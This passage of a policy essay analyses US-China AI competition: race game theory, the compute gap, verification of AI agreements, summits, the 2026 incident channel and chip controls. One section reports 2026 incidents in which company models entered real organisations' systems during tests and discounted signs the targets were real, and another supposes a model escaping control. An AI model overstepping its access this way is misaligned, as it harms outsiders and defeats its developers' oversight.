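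States that learn they are far apart in the race compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead. The first effect is larger unless small leads are highly decisive, so Kreps's case for a faster and more open race depends on small leads not deciding it. Secrecy is also dangerous, because states may overestimate a rival. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

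Fudenberg and Koh find that openness helps for another reason. If a company can hide progress until it releases a model, it can break an agreement to go slowly and build a lead before its rival responds. If safety advances at half speed, a year of hidden racing gives the company a lead worth half a year of full-speed development. Outside evaluators who track unreleased models would let the rival respond sooner. Information about who is ahead can intensify a sprint, but information about whether a rival is complying makes an agreement easier to keep. An inspection system might provide both, so its designers have to consider what it reports as well as how much.

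A state that is slightly behind can be more dangerous than one that has caught up. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that this happens when the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is capable, because cutting corners on safety is its best chance of winning. If hostility is only moderate, or the laggard is far behind, it tends to wait, and the danger rises if it catches up. American export controls could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how far behind they leave China and how much China fears an American victory.

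Roussel and colleagues also find cases in which the leader prefers to pause but the laggard keeps racing, hoping to overtake it. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and vary how bad the catastrophe would be. Pausing is rational in more cases when the states are uncertain what it takes to build superintelligence, because neither can be confident that a sprint would succeed.

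One remedy is for the leader to share some technical discoveries if the laggard gives up the dangerous technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) shows that such a bargain can be self-enforcing. But if the prize for coming first is large, the bargain works only when the gap between the rivals is neither too wide nor too narrow.

### How much a lead is worth

In the invented game, the threshold between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt is the lone racer's payoff minus 4, divided by 20. If rivals copy its advances quickly and racing alone is worth only 6, the threshold falls from 0.3 to 0.1. If a lead lets the winner dominate its rival and racing alone is worth 20, the threshold rises to 0.8. How dangerous AI has to be before selfish states will restrain it therefore depends partly on whether AI leads last.

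The United States has far more AI computing power than China. Colin Kahl's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) puts American companies' share of the world total at about 70 per cent and Chinese companies' share at about 10 per cent. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has computing power equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and projects 141,000 by early 2028. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that the Huawei site had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

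China will struggle to close this gap with its own chips. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, an essential component, as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Nvidia should also get nearly 3 times as much computing power from each unit of memory in 2026 and 9 times as much in 2028. Multiplying these ratios puts Nvidia's total output of computing power at roughly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

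But the United States could lose much of its lead by selling chips to China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until at least 2028 or 2029.

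The huge American advantage in chips has so far produced a fairly short lead in what models can do. Kahl reported in January 2026 that the best American and Chinese models already differed little for many everyday tasks, such as translation and routine code. By December the best models that anyone could download were Chinese, and they trailed the best American models by some months. Once a company publishes a model's weights, other countries can use it without repeating the training.

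A short lead could still be decisive if progress became fast enough. If some measure of capability doubles every year, a country six months ahead scores about 1.4 times as high as its rival. If the measure doubles every three months, the same lead makes the country's score 4 times as high. Published models don't show how far ahead a company's unreleased systems are. Present evidence suggests that rivals can copy a leader's advances, but it is a weaker guide to a period in which AI does most of the research and companies keep the results secret.

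Kahl also sees several AI races rather than one. He expects an "asymmetric" division of leadership, in which the United States could lead in advanced models while China leads in cheap ones that spread around the world, or in putting AI into factories and robots. Winning any one race would then be less valuable, though military AI could be an exception. Powell's work on relative gains implies that a small advantage in military AI could still block agreement if it gave one side a realistic chance of winning a war.

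### Who the danger would harm

Incidents in 2026 showed that the harm from AI developers' mistakes can fall on others. Anthropic, Google and Meta confirmed that their models had entered other organisations' real computer systems during tests. In four cases that Anthropic disclosed, the instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted signs that their targets were real.

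These incidents make some loss of control more plausible and show that the harm can spread to outsiders. They are weak evidence about the probability of a catastrophe that would hurt the United States and China equally. Better containment by the companies would also prevent many such accidents without help from a rival government.

Other dangers differ in how widely the harm would spread. A faulty AI system that shut down a country's own power grid would mainly hurt that country, so its government would have a selfish reason to be careful even in a race. A model that helped terrorists make a contagious pathogen could harm everyone, wherever it was developed. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) extends game models of US-Chinese competition to include risks that accumulate, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems.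 He finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation on non-proliferation, a kind of cooperation that realists also expect.

The incentive to race also depends on whether the loser's AI could cause a catastrophe. The LessWrong post assumes that only the winner's could. In a comment, its author accepts that if the loser's could too, restraint could become the best choice regardless of what the rival does. A second racer would then double the danger, and governments that understood this might restrain themselves without a treaty, but only if they thought the danger was high.

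### What inspectors could check

In an AI agreement, limits on large physical objects would be the easiest to verify and limits on ideas the hardest. The table lists the main possibilities.

| What an agreement might limit | How to check it | What could escape notice | What a rival might learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced chips | Track sales from the few manufacturers and count installed chips | Smuggled chips and undeclared factories | The size of a country's reserves |
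| Large data centres | Use satellites, electricity records and visits | Computing power spread over many small sites | Locations and weak points |
| Large training runs | Keep records on the chips and repeat samples of the work | Training on undeclared chips | Model weights and training methods |
| Algorithms | Interview staff and protect whistleblowers | Most new ideas | Research secrets |
| Later uses of a model | Monitor the chips that run it | Copies on undeclared computers | Military and commercial secrets |

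Outsiders can already learn a good deal about data centres without sending inspectors inside. Epoch AI estimated the size of Huawei's site from satellite images, the site's cooling equipment, company statements and what it knew about chip supply and efficiency. These methods show how much computing a site can do, but not whether its operators are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

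Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that training could be checked by having chips occasionally save a compact fingerprint of a model's weights. The developer would later give a record of the training to inspectors, who would repeat parts of it to see whether the results matched the fingerprints. This could work only if inspectors knew where most of the advanced chips were, since a developer could otherwise cheat by using chips that kept no records. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues described several largely independent checks, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. Several checks are harder to evade than one, but engineers still have to build and test much of the equipment.

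Better algorithms would gradually weaken a limit based on computing power. If the number of chips needed to train a given model halved each year, a model that once needed 100,000 chips would need about 3,000 after five years. In 2025, MIRI researchers proposed a very strict remedy, a draft treaty that would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips and would restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. Huawei's site is about 5,000 times that threshold, by Epoch AI's estimate. Inspectors can find sites like Huawei's much more easily than they can find 17 chips in an office, and research ideas are even harder to detect.

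The trade-off between transparency and security is therefore severe, as Vaynman and Volpe argue in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues. A full list of data centres, for example, could help a rival plan sabotage. Inspections could reveal less if they used equipment that reports only whether a training run exceeds a limit, like the sensor at the Soviet missile factory, but both governments would have to trust that the equipment wasn't secretly sending more information.

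How good the monitoring has to be depends on the game. In the stag hunt between two frightened governments, with *p* at 0.4, inspections that raised a state's confidence in its rival from 50 to 70 per cent would be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma between two confident governments, the same inspections could be useless unless they caught cheating early enough for the other state to respond before the cheater's lead became decisive.

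Rivals can work on these methods before they agree on any limit. Bucknall and colleagues' *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) compares four areas of safety research by the risks that joint work might advance dangerous capabilities in general, help the rival more than oneself, reveal sensitive information, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm. The paper finds verification and shared safety protocols the most suitable areas. Tests for dangerous capabilities are harder to share because a good test of whether a model can help make a weapon may contain useful information about making one. Rivals also have a practical reason to research verification together, since neither government is likely to trust monitoring equipment that the other designed alone.

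## What governments have done about AI since 2023

The United States and China have not yet needed monitoring equipment, because nothing they have agreed to on AI sets a limit that an inspector could measure. Institutionalists would not expect such a limit this early, since they think cooperation begins with small promises. We can judge whether cooperation is growing by asking what each step required powerful states to give up, who could check that they complied, and whether it committed them to more than the previous step did.

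### The summits

Britain held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the risks together and backed an international scientific report, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led. No signatory had to change anything it was doing. The declaration may still have had some value, because in a stag hunt it helps the American and Chinese governments to know that they both see the danger. But it did not show how likely either government thought a catastrophe was.

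| Summit | Who signed the main statement | Who stayed out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Neither leading AI power |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the United States | China, which attended |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | The United States and Britain |
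| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Neither leading AI power |

The most specific promises came from companies. At Seoul, 16 of them, including China's Zhipu AI, said they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company could set its own thresholds and judge for itself whether it had crossed them.

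The Paris statement was mostly about making AI inclusive and sustainable. The United States did not sign it, and Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry. Britain also refused to sign, complaining that the text did too little about national security. A year later the Trump administration endorsed the New Delhi declaration, whose commitments were voluntary, but Kratsios told that summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI. The declarations gained signatories without becoming more demanding, as Barrett's model of shallow treaties would predict.

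Neither school explains very well why the United States signed in Seoul but refused to in Paris. American companies led the field on both dates, and the information available to governments had not changed much in the nine months between. The main difference was that Trump had replaced Biden.

A separate series of summits on military AI has lost support. In The Hague in 2023, the United States and China both joined about 60 countries in a general call for responsible use. China declined to endorse a more detailed document in Seoul in 2024. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China signed.

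### A treaty and a scientific panel

The first binding international treaty on AI came from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it when it opened for signature in September 2024. It requires members to make sure public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But members can decide how to deal with private companies, they don't have to apply the treaty to national security, and it doesn't cover defence. These are the areas where a great power would least want limits. Members report on what they have done, and no inspectors check the reports. The treaty is therefore an example of a legally binding agreement that requires little of the strongest states.

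At the United Nations, the United States and China at first supported each other's proposals. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted without a vote an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that China co-sponsored. In July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI. In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises research on non-military AI and can't tell governments what to do.

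The United States opposed the UN's AI panel even though the panel only gathers information. When the General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's authority. Realists expect a leading state to resist limits on its power, but this panel imposes none. The opposition should surprise institutionalists more, because they expect states to accept information-gathering bodies before any other kind.

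### China's own organisation

In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with its headquarters in Shanghai. In June 2026, before the organisation existed, Guey, Bougault and colleagues tried to establish where it would fit among existing institutions. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) classifies fifteen bodies, laws and declarations by who may join, how much formal structure they have and what they emphasise.

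They gave each one a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on each of several principles. They then added the scores for sovereignty, development and openness, and subtracted those for rights and safety. A body that fully emphasised the first three and half-emphasised the other two would score 3 − 1 = +2. Breadth of membership runs from 0 for a small club to 1 for a body open to every state. Formalisation counts how many of five things a body has: a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. These are seven of the fifteen:

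| Body or document | Who may join | Orientation | Breadth | Formalisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| China's 2023 AI governance initiative | Any state | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | A club | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Any state | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Any state | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
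| Council of Europe convention | States with shared values | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | A region | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Only WAICO and the Chinese initiative that preceded it combine universal membership with a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development. Western-led bodies tend to admit states that share their values and to focus on rights and safety. UN bodies admit all states but also stress human rights. Guey and colleagues conclude that China is engaged in "competitive regime creation", a term Julia Morse and Keohane used in 2014 for dissatisfied states building new institutions to challenge the rules of existing ones.

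WAICO fills a narrower gap than it sounds. UNESCO's recommendation is also open to every state, and it scores only half a point below China's 2023 initiative, a difference that changing one principle's score from 0.5 to 1 would close. The coding also compares a proposal with finished legal texts, and founders can promise more in a proposal than they later fund. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, though they publish their coding so that others can dispute it, and they openly acknowledge how little of the organisation existed.

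Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Xinhua named China, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories, which make up about 15 per cent of the UN's members. The agreement commits the organisation to promoting AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". WAICO is open to all countries but has so far attracted far fewer than the New Delhi declaration did, although signing a declaration is easier than joining an organisation.

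UN Secretary-General Guterres attended the WAICO signing. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he calls WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative and says a handful of countries or companies can't be allowed to govern AI. China has also continued to support the UN's own AI bodies. China's rivals could still see WAICO as the start of the separate order that Mearsheimer predicts. It will look more like one if its members begin to adopt technical standards that conflict with those used elsewhere, and more like an addition to the existing order if it mainly provides training and computing power to countries that have little of either.

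China seems to have given up very little in the founding agreement. None of the aims that Xinhua reports would limit Chinese models or let foreigners inspect them. Hosting the organisation may be expensive, but it also brings influence.

The United States has also been forming groups, including an agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. When a reporter asked about it on 16 November, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles, as China News Service (2026) reported in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*. Carr would have recognised this as a state presenting its own interests as humanity's, since four months earlier China had founded an organisation in which it is by far the strongest AI power.

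### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two leading powers, the United States and China, have also held direct talks. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round.

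In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. It was more definite than anything from the Geneva talks, but it required nothing new of the United States, which had already made the same promise with Britain and France in 2022. Neither side could check the other's command systems, and neither had an obvious reason to hand the decision to AI.

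Trump then replaced Biden, and little more happened until 2026. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists better communication about AI risks among the results of the first two meetings, along with a US$30 billion package of tariff cuts and an extended trade truce.

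US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the incident channel to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out chip export controls. China's commerce ministry said that the two governments had held their "first dialogue" on AI during that month's trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first under the trade mechanism, but the two governments had already held AI talks in Geneva two years earlier. Calling the new dialogue the first suggests that little of the Geneva forum had survived.

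Both governments announced the channel on 26 September, after Xi's state visit, in slightly different words. Stan (2026) quotes the American wording from a White House fact sheet in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its wording in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh of eight items.

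| | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Their subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| The next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| The channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list never uses it. The difference is probably cosmetic, because the Trump administration uses the term for AI in general. Neither account defines an incident, which matters more. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what notice each side would have to give. In mid-November there was still no public information about who would staff the channel or what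 would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

A channel like this can be useful even between enemies, but it won't necessarily carry every warning. Suppose that an American model escapes its developer's control and enters a Chinese network. Let *q* be the chance that China would notice and mistake the accident for an attack, *L* the loss to the United States if China retaliated, and *d* the cost of admitting the accident. The United States does better to send a warning if

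*qL* > *d*.

If *L* is 100 and *d* is 10, the United States will warn China when *q* is above 10 per cent. It will keep quiet about an equally alarming accident inside an American laboratory if China is unlikely to find out. China faces the same choice about its own accidents.

This weakens the institutionalist hope that each year without an alert will build trust. Without another source of information, China can't tell whether a lack of alerts means that American companies had no serious accidents or that Washington hid them. The channel should therefore be better at preventing a war started by mistake than at showing either government how safely the other develops AI. Realists and institutionalists can both accept the goal of preventing such a war, but only evidence of safe development would help with a deeper agreement.

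American officials seem wary of deeper cooperation. Kratsios said the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and Stan reports that Washington has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. This worry is odd for anyone who thinks institutions have little influence of their own. Kratsios apparently shares the institutionalist expectation that small forums can grow into institutions that constrain powerful states, and he wants to prevent that.

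Bessent was more positive, saying in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be a bigger step than exchanging views, because a government that explains how it tests a model may also reveal what the model can do. Bucknall and colleagues made a similar point about tests for dangerous capabilities.

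### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him giving two versions of the agreement. In the first, humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while in the second, neither side would launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. A general who approved an attack and then let software choose every target would satisfy the second version but perhaps not the first.

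Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, mentions no agreement on military AI. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is compatible with what Bessent described, but Xi was calling for it, and the account does not present it as something both leaders accepted. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

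The new understanding covers many more weapons than the 2024 statement, but the evidence that both governments accept it is weaker. It would also be harder to verify. An inspector might confirm that a command post has a button for a human to press, but couldn't easily tell whether the officer pressing it had time to reject the machine's output. Armed forces that value speed would have some reason to reduce the officer's role to a formality.

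Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. His remarks clearly express the realist position. Realists would say the two governments agreed because the promise did not affect their contest for power.

It is unclear whether the separate November exchange took place. A photo caption in Abiri's column for Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published five days after the leaders met, still describes the next dialogue as scheduled for November. By early December, neither government appears to have announced that it had happened. Officials may have met privately, or may count the leaders' conversation as the dialogue. If the dialogue missed its first deadline, that would be a poor start for an institution meant to make contact regular. Abiri proposes that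 the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. An agreement on that could be the first to place a real burden on companies in both countries.

Observers also disagree about how much depends on the two leaders. In an Associated Press story that ABC News carried in September, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, described the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Ng quotes Trump telling Xi in Shenzhen that "as long as you and I are in charge", there would never be a problem. An institution is supposed to keep working after its founders have gone, but if Trump is right, this arrangement may last no longer than the Geneva talks did.

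### Chips

While the two governments were making these promises, they were also competing over advanced chips, and their decisions about chips have cost both of them much more than the promises have. The United States first restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia designed slightly weaker versions to stay within the rules, and in October 2023 the United States banned those too. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory to the controls. China responded the next day by banning exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, metals used in making chips and other electronics.

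The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened the controls. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. By August it had allowed them again in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. That December, Trump said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved customers if the government received 25 per cent.

Realists should find these sales surprising, because they expect a state to withhold what its rival needs, and selling large numbers of H200 chips could eliminate much of the United States' lead in computing power. Selling them for a share of the revenue looks more like what a government would do if it cared about absolute gains. The administration's defenders argued that sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology and take customers from Huawei. A realist can adopt that argument but could equally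 have praised a ban. Ruggie complained about this sort of flexibility.

China's reaction fits realism much better. Its regulators questioned whether the H20 was secure and discouraged companies from buying it. In November 2026 AsiaOne quoted Bessent describing a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China built up its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. Bessent had an interest in playing down the sales, and American licence conditions may have put off some buyers. Even so, China seems to have passed up computing power it could use now to avoid relying on a rival that could cut off the supply later. Fear of such dependence is the second of Waltz's two reasons why states hold back from profitable deals.

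The United States also needs China's rare earths, the metals that go into magnets, motors and many weapons. In 2025 China restricted their export in response to American tariffs. It suspended the broadest of these controls after Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October, and the United States suspended some of its own export restrictions in return. That bargain required larger concessions than any of the promises about AI safety, and each side could check it by watching what arrived at its ports. It was also temporary. The wider truce now runs until 10 January 2027, and ABC News reports that in September the White House was still trying to get rare-earth shipments back to "appropriate levels".

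On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the chip controls again. The new rules cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power, closing one of the gaps that Dodge and Hochberg had complained about. The H200 remains the best chip that China can buy under licence. The timing shows that the two governments have kept safety separate from competition. Keeping chips out of the safety talks probably made it easier to agree on the incident channel, but it also meant that the United States could not offer its most valuable concession in exchange for verified limits on Chinese AI.

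### Scoring the record

In the table below, a school scores 1 if it would lead us to expect what happened, −1 if it would lead us to expect otherwise, and 0 if it gives little basis for a prediction either way. Other readers could reasonably change several of the scores.

| What happened | Realism | Institutionalism | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summit declarations gained signatories but not depth | 1 | 0 | Promises stayed cheap. Institutionalists expect forums to form early, but also to deepen. |
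| The Council of Europe treaty left out defence | 1 | 1 | Like-minded states made rules where the rules cost them little. |
| The United States opposed the UN panel | 0 | −1 | The panel takes no power from anyone and only supplies information. |
| China founded WAICO | 1 | 1 | It fits separate blocs, and also Keohane's account of dissatisfied states building rival institutions. |
| The Geneva talks lapsed after one meeting | 1 | −1 | Repeated contact did not lead to more contact. |
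| Biden and Xi agreed on human control of nuclear weapons | 1 | 1 | Both wanted the same thing already. |
| Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel | 1 | 1 | Each gains from warnings and gives up almost nothing. |
| Washington tightened chip controls and kept them out of the talks | 1 | 0 | A leading state protected its lead. |
| Washington licensed the H200 | −1 | 0 | It sold its main rival a valuable source of power. |
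| China bought few H200s | 1 | 0 | It gave up immediate gains to avoid dependence. |
| Total | 7 | 2 | |

Four of the ten rows give both schools a point, so they don't help us choose between the two schools. These include the nuclear statement and the incident channel, the examples that supporters of cooperation mention most often. On the other six rows, realism scores 3 and institutionalism −2. The three rows on chips, a subject institutionalism hardly covers, add only one point to realism's lead. Without them, realism would still lead by 6 to 2 across the remaining seven rows.

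Realism's lead in the count is weaker evidence than it looks. Realism gets a point whenever powerful states agree to something that demands little of them, but such agreements are common at the start of almost any negotiation, including some that later produced demanding ones. The record also covers only three years, and the Montreal Protocol and the first SALT agreements both took much longer than that to negotiate. The count also weights every row equally, though the H200 decision could matter more than all the summit declarations combined.

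Some of the largest changes fit neither realism nor liberal institutionalism. Under Biden, the United States signed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations and the Council of Europe treaty, and sponsored a UN resolution on AI. Under Trump, it refused to sign the Paris summit statement and voted against the UN panel, while remaining the leading AI power. Moravcsik's view that governments' aims come from domestic politics explains this shift better than either school. But the Biden administration also tightened the chip controls in 2023 and 2024, so the change of president affected Washington's attitude to international forums more than its determination to stay ahead of China.

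Neither school has yet faced the event that would count most against it. Realism would be hardest to defend if the American government accepted a verified limit on its AI while it was still ahead and did not fear its own models. The worst evidence for institutionalism would have been either government refusing even to discuss warning the other about accidents that neither wants. The incident channel shows that both were willing to discuss it, but if the channel stayed undefined and unused while accidents got worse, that would count against institutionalism nearly as much.
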